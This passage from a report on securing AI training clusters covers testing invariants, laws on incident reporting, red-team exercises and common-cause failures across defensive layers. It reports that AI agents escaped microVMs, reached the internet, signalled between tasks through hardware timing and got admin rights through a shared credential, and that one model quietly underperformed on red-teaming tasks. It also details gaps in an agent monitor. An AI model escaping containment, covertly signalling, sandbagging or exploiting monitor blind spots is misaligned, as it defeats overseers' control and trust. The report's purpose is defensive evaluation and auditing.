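| Forecast and suggested pumping plan | Write to its own screen |
| Network drawings and controller programs | Nothing, because they would help an attacker |
| Pumps and valves | Never write |
| Chlorine and other chemical doses | Never write |
| Alarm limits and safety cut-outs | Never write |
| Original sensor records | Never write |

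The control network sends its readings through a one-way data diode to a server on the business side, where the tool runs. The bans on writing to the control network therefore don't depend on a permission setting that somebody could change. Each afternoon an operator reads the suggested plan, compares it with the same day last week and, if they accept it, enters it by hand at the control desk. With only one plan a day, the operator has time to think about it.

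Now suppose a faulty flow meter leads the tool to forecast 18 million litres instead of 25 million. That is 28 per cent below normal, and the utility's rule is to reject any plan that differs from normal by more than 15 per cent unless a second operator can explain why. If the operator accepts the plan anyway, the tanks would have to supply the missing seven million litres over the day. They start with only six million, so at a steady rate they would run dry after about 20 and a half hours.

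A simple level switch prevents this. Regardless of the forecast, it starts the pumps when the tanks fall to 2.4 million litres, which happens after about 12 hours. The switch has no network connection and no AI-specific logic.

The utility also returns to its old fixed schedule if the forecast misses by more than 10 per cent on three days in a row. Once a month the operators work a shift without the tool. Supervisors occasionally put a wrong forecast into a training simulator to see whether anyone catches it.

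A chatbot that explains the forecast can run on the business side too. It may invent an explanation or follow an instruction hidden in a document, so the operator should judge the plan by the measurements.

### Who has to do what by law

The main measures differ in whom they cover and how they define an incident. The amounts below are upper limits. Where a measure gives both a sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover, the higher one applies.

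| Measure | Who it covers | Reporting deadline | Highest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Data centres of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 if only their owner uses them | 24 hours, then a report within 72 | £17 million or 4% of turnover | Still a bill on 10 September 2026 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including data centres, energy, water and transport | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month | At least €10 million or 2% for "essential" entities | National laws due since October 2024 |
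| EU AI Act and its code of practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3%, under the Act | Code voluntary; the Act set August 2026 for the first fines |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
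| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Operators that CISA's final rule identifies | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | No fixed fine; subpoenas and court action | Passed in 2022; duties need a final rule |

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gives them more government support in an emergency but imposes no security duties. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would impose such duties by regulating data centres as essential services. Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that data centres would also have to alert customers if a significant incident may affect them.

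MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reported that the bill went to the House of Lords in June 2026. On 10 September, Gowling WLG's *Data and Cyber School* still described it as awaiting passage. Royal Assent alone wouldn't start the new duties, which need secondary legislation and codes of practice, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*.

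The UK government justifies the bill by noting that 62 per cent of large businesses rely on data centre services. The trade publication Capacity's *UK data centres are now national security targets* (2025) reported a mixed reception. Some MPs wanted a strategy for reducing dependence on foreign technology, but the Commons rejected an amendment proposing one by 255 votes to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

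NIS2 covers commercial data centres and most sizeable utilities in the EU. It requires measures such as access control, supply-chain security and, where appropriate, multifactor login. More detailed EU rules treat compromised physical access to a data centre as a significant incident in itself. The directive works through national laws, so a company has to check the law in each country where it operates. Many countries were late in passing these laws, and the European Commission formally warned 19 of them in May 2025.

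The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them against cyberattack. Signing the code of practice is one way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter asks companies to state which attackers they intend to withstand, and to report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days. The shortest deadline, two days, applies when a model is involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act still applies to Meta.

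SB 53 is weaker on theft. Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights, and California can penalise them for breaking their own published framework. But stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or injury, so a company whose best model was stolen might have nothing to report under that heading. A developer may also have to report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether OpenAI's July incident met that test.

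OpenAI uses a single governance framework for both regimes. Its American company is responsible in California and its Irish company in the EU. The framework describes severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. SB 53 also counts serious injuries towards the threshold of 50. Before the law passed, OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, while Anthropic endorsed the bill.

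The laboratory's best model could fall below both thresholds and still be worth stealing. If each of the laboratory's 1,600 training GPUs performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching 10²⁵ operations takes 181 days and reaching 10²⁶ takes about five years. The British bill would probably not cover its 2.5-megawatt site either if nobody else uses the data centre, and NIS2 exempts in-house data centres as such. The laboratory's customers may impose stricter security by contract than any of these laws would.

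Federal duties in the United States depend mostly on the sector. Owners of the high-voltage grid must follow security standards and report a confirmed cyber incident within an hour, and they can be fined more than $1 million a day per violation. Federal directives have required designated pipeline and rail operators to report within 24 hours. Water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their control systems, every five years. The utility in the example would be covered by the US water rule but not by Britain's existing rules, which apply only to utilities serving at least 200,000 people.

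CIRCIA is meant to fill the gaps between sectors. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026. Operators should check whether the rule is in force and covers them before relying on the 72-hour deadline.

CISA's guides on zero trust and AI for control systems remain advisory. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026) reports that experts have told a House subcommittee the federal government must do more to recognise what an attack on data centres could do. The FBI has increased its contact with data centre owners.

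## Testing whether the controls hold

Most laws and standards require an organisation to describe its controls, but a cluster changes every day, and someone may have accidentally undone a control set up last month. The organisation can check whether its controls still work by writing its design as security invariants (statements that must always hold) and repeatedly trying to violate each one.

An invariant should be specific enough for a test to disprove. "No evaluation job can reach the internet" meets this standard because a single message from a job arriving at an outside server would prove it false. "Agents have restricted network access" is useless as an invariant because no test result could contradict it.

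### Starting from a broken layer

If a test program in a sandbox tries to open a web page and fails, either the sandbox's network controls or the cluster's may have stopped it. The result would look the same even if one of them had been broken for weeks. Testers should therefore start with the access an attacker would gain from a single failure. They can test the cluster's controls alone by running a program with administrator rights on the server that hosts the microVM, and the sandbox's controls alone by switching off the cluster's controls in an isolated copy.

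A test of whether an agent can escape its sandbox needs a second boundary in case the agent succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench to measure whether AI agents can escape from containers. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that gets out of the container still can't reach real infrastructure.

The test may also be faulty. Staff should occasionally run it on a copy of the system with a deliberate security hole. If the test misses the hole, a pass on the real system is not evidence that the controls work.

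Controls need repeated testing because a system that passes once can develop gaps later. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, several harmless-looking changes made over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) reported that the company's upgrades after July had proved insufficient by September. If a gap opens at a random moment, weekly tests leave it undetected for three and a half days on average, and hourly tests for 30 minutes. Weekly tests are too slow for the most important boundaries, since OpenAI's agents gained the equivalent of administrator access to one of Hugging Face's clusters between 11 and 13 July.

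The hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 GPUs adopts these ten invariants. In most of the tests, the tester starts with access that an attacker shouldn't have:

| Invariant | Test | Frequency | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation job can reach the internet | From a server it controls, a program tries direct connections, name lookups and every permitted service | Hourly, and after each network change | The laboratory's outside test server receives nothing |
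| Separate jobs can't exchange messages | Two jobs with administrator rights try to pass a random number | Daily | No number gets through a shared service, and any signal through hardware timing raises an alert |
| No workload can change network rules, job labels or access policy | A job with a stolen scheduler credential tries to change each one | Daily, and after each scheduler update | The system refuses and logs every attempt |
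| A job's credentials stop working within an hour of its end | A program reuses credentials copied from finished jobs | Hourly | Every service refuses them |
| No one person can export weights | A tester with one approver's account and hardware key requests a dummy model | Weekly | The store refuses, and security staff get an alert within five minutes |
| The inference segment never sends more than 1.6 Mbit/s | A tester who controls all 30 servers sends random data at a quiet hour | Weekly | A meter outside the segment never shows a higher rate |
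| The weight key goes only to approved software and firmware | A server with an altered program, then one with old firmware, requests a test key | Daily, and after each change to the approved list | The key broker refuses both |
| Nobody on the cluster can alter its logs | A tester with a cluster administrator's account tries to delete a marked entry | Daily | The entry survives in the separate log system |
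| Any job stops within 60 seconds of a stop command | Staff disable the normal stop mechanism for a test job, then order it to stop | Daily, on a random server | The job produces no output or traffic after 60 seconds |
| No cluster job can command cooling or power | A tester who controls the scheduler sends commands to a dummy controller | Monthly, and after building work | The dummy controller receives nothing |

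The laboratory disables the normal stop mechanism because it may fail when staff need it. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when staff needed it in September.

When a test fails, the laboratory pauses every job that depends on the broken invariant. Staff have to explain the failure before anyone restarts the jobs, even if the test passes on a rerun, because a boundary that holds only some of the time won't stop a program that can try a thousand times.

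### OpenAI's October exercise

Fixed tests find only the kinds of failure their writers thought of. AI red-teaming of infrastructure can find others, because the models look for their own ways through the controls. OpenAI described a large exercise of this kind on 23 October 2026. Teams of its strongest models, given source code and favourable starting positions, attacked copies of its new training environment. They tried to get online, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

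According to Constantin, the teams included an upcoming model called GPT-6 Astra Cyber and used hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100,000 tokens a second, generating 300 billion would take about five weeks, so a small laboratory could hardly repeat the exercise and would have to concentrate on the few boundaries whose failure would do the most damage.

The agents found flaws in three kinds of boundary:

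- **Virtual machines.** Some agents combined several bugs to escape from microVMs.
- **Network isolation.** They found new paths to the internet.
- **Separation between tasks.** Some agents signalled between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware.

The fixes that OpenAI sent to Kata Containers, gVisor, Moby and the Linux kernel also help other organisations that run this software. The company added monitoring for the hidden signals.

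The agents had source code and a head start. An agent in an ordinary training run would have to discover much of what they were given, so the exercise probably overstates how easily such an agent would escape. For the same reason, a boundary that held in the exercise deserves more confidence than one that held in a test from outside.

OpenAI concluded that the agents had found no easy way to escape that its monitors would miss. This doesn't rule out other ways to escape, and the company expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. The conclusion also depends on the monitors, since an escape counts as contained only if someone notices and stops it in time.

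### The trouble with testing oneself

In an exercise like this, the developer chooses the target, supplies the attacker and decides what counts as a serious failure. Staff may miss the same weaknesses when they test the system that they missed when they built it, and they also want the paused research to restart.

Models used to test their own developer's controls also may not try very hard. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If such a model finds no weakness in a boundary, the boundary may be strong or the model may have held back. The report doesn't show that the agents in the containment exercise held back.

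The laboratory can check for this by planting flaws. If its testing model normally finds 90 per cent of them but finds only 13 of 20 similar flaws in an exercise, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a result that poor would happen by chance about once in 400 exercises. Old bugs that staff have fixed and then put back work better than invented ones, because a model that recognises a planted flaw could report it and withhold a real one. The laboratory should also use another company's model and some human testers.

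Test conditions also affect the results. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. A test with that setup would be weak evidence of how the models behave in a research run without it.

### What outside testers add

OpenAI has let outsiders test its monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work, ending on 11 August, by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research. The two had access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff.

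They estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). For the company's internal coding agents, the figure was 99.2 per cent. But the monitor skipped the steps in which an agent condensed its memory, which left about 10 per cent of the eligible coding traffic unmonitored from May to July. If both figures apply to the same months, the monitor covered about 89 per cent of all internal coding-agent traffic.

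The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to its user. An agent that kept working could have postponed the check indefinitely, though the testers couldn't determine whether any had. They found another flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions.

OpenAI's staff had already spotted the memory problem and fixed it during the review. The company says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the testers haven't verified this. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July, so their results don't show how well the later version works.

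METR (2026) reports that, in a similar exercise at Anthropic, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the agent monitoring and security systems described in the company's published risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the report's major claims. Basing an audit on published claims is useful because the company has to say in advance what it believes, and readers can see which claims the tester challenged.

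Outside testers still depend on the company for access, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite them back. For their separate investigation of the July incident, staff from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days. METR took no payment, as usual, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 in free API credits. OpenAI could redact the report, and its planned repairs were outside the investigation's scope. The work still had value despite these terms, since the investigators published plenty that embarrassed the company.

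In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would test OpenAI's defences using its models. This adds new people and methods, but if the models hold back, Cathedral's tests may have the same weakness as OpenAI's own.

The laboratory's contract with an auditor should let the auditor choose some of the targets, retest the repairs, and publish a summary after a set period for repairs. It should also guarantee full payment whatever the result.

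### Turning test results into a safety case

Test results alone don't show that a run is safe enough to start. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The writer has to connect each claim to its evidence, which makes it harder to present successful tests as proof of something they didn't cover.

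For its hacking tests, the laboratory's case could run as follows:

1. **Claim:** the tests will not damage any system outside the laboratory.
2. **Argument:** an agent would have to escape its microVM and cross the segment's network controls, and staff would stop it before it did harm.
3. **Evidence:** results for the invariants on internet access, network rules and stopping jobs, with every failure since the last repair.
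4. **Assumptions:** the new model is no better at finding flaws than the models that tested the boundary, and the controls don't fail for the same reason.
5. **Withdrawal:** the case lapses if any of those invariants fails or a new checkpoint finds a flaw that the testers missed.

The first assumption, that the model's ability is limited, is the weakest, because the laboratory is running the tests to find out how capable the model is. It could first let the new checkpoint attack a copy of the boundary enclosed in a second boundary, as AISI does with containers.

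OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar behaviour. An aircraft engineer can use records of how often a part has failed, but last year's tests are weak evidence about a model that is much better at hacking.

The value of a safety case also depends on who reviews it. Without an outside reviewer, a company could write a persuasive argument for a decision it has already made. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to support third-party work in this area and to consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future rules.

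### How shared causes undermine layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes its safeguards as defence in depth, with several layers so that a single failure isn't enough to defeat them. The layers add much less protection when they can fail for the same reason.

Suppose an attack has to pass three controls, and each fails in 1 per cent of attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in a million attempts. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each control's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. If *p* is each control's failure rate and *b* is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that all three fail is

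*b* × *p* + ((1 − *b*) × *p*)³

With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.05, the first part is 0.0005 and the second is less than one in a million. The three controls therefore fail together about once in 2,000 attempts, which is 500 times as often as in the independent case. Over 20,000 attempts, the results look like this:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all three fail | Expected breaches in 20,000 attempts |
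|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 5% | About 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| 20% | About 1 in 500 | 40 |

A fourth control that shared the same common cause of failure would leave the chance of a breach at about 1 in 2,000. Cutting the share of failures due to that cause from 5 to 1 per cent would make a breach five times rarer. A laboratory with money for one more project should therefore usually make its existing controls more independent rather than buy another.

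These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI clusters. They may also be too optimistic, because accidents happen at random, while a capable agent looks for the one weakness that gives it access to everything.

The shared credential for OpenAI's package mirror shows how this happens. Agents could use it to leave one another messages without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI's report explains that in June they used it with a flaw in the mirror's software to gain administrator rights. The separation between jobs and the block on internet access both depended on the mirror, so they were not independent controls.

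To find such dependencies, the laboratory lists what each control needs: its software, credentials, administrators, source of settings and update service. Suppose its sandbox, the firewall on each server's network card and the cluster's outer firewall all run on Linux, and both firewalls read their rules from one repository. A single kernel flaw might then affect all three, and an attacker with a stolen repository account could open both firewalls. Giving the firewalls separate repositories and administrators takes less work than replacing the operating system on one of them, but only the replacement would prevent a single Linux kernel flaw from affecting all three controls.

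Some common causes of failure will remain. The same security team probably manages all three controls, and two products with different names may contain the same open-source library. The laboratory should record these shared dependencies in the safety case and place its monitoring where it would still work if they failed.

### Whether zero trust reduces breaches

There is little evidence that zero trust as a whole prevents breaches. Government assessments mostly measure whether an organisation has carried out its zero-trust plan. Pentagon officials reported in 2024 that the Navy's Flank Speed cloud service had met 151 of the Defense Department's 152 zero-trust activities, after assessments that included simulated attacks. This is better evidence than a form the Navy filled in itself, but the department was grading its own service against its own list and had no similar service without zero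 trust for comparison.

The GAO's August 2026 review of civilian agencies is more independent, and it found large gaps. But it examined whether agencies' plans followed the federal guidance, so it can't show whether agencies with better plans had fewer breaches. The breach of the Air Force's Cloud One shows that a zero-trust system can fail, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often such systems do.

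Industry studies give more impressive numbers. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2021* from IBM, which sells zero-trust products, covered 537 organisations. It put the average cost of a breach at $5.04 million for those without zero trust and $3.28 million for those with a mature programme. Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so the study can't show whether zero trust prevents them. Organisations with mature programmes may also have had larger security budgets and better staff.

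A Gartner survey of 303 security leaders, published in 2024, found that zero trust typically covered half or less of an organisation's environment and reduced its overall risk by a quarter or less. These figures are the leaders' own estimates, and Gartner sells advice on the subject.

The evidence is stronger for some individual measures. A 2023 Microsoft study of business accounts on the company's cloud found that multifactor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by about 99 per cent. Microsoft sells the login service, but the study at least compared accounts with and without the measure. The result applies to outsiders who steal or guess passwords and has little bearing on a workload that starts inside the cluster with valid credentials.

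A study directly comparing breach rates with and without zero trust would have to be large. If 5 per cent of organisations suffer a serious breach each year and zero trust halves that rate, researchers would need about 900 organisations with it and 900 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in one year. Organisations with zero trust would also have better logging, so they would discover breaches that the others missed, which would distort the comparison.

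Too few companies train the most capable models for such a study to be possible. These companies could instead publish how often each of their invariants fails and how long each failure lasts, and let an outside auditor check the figures.
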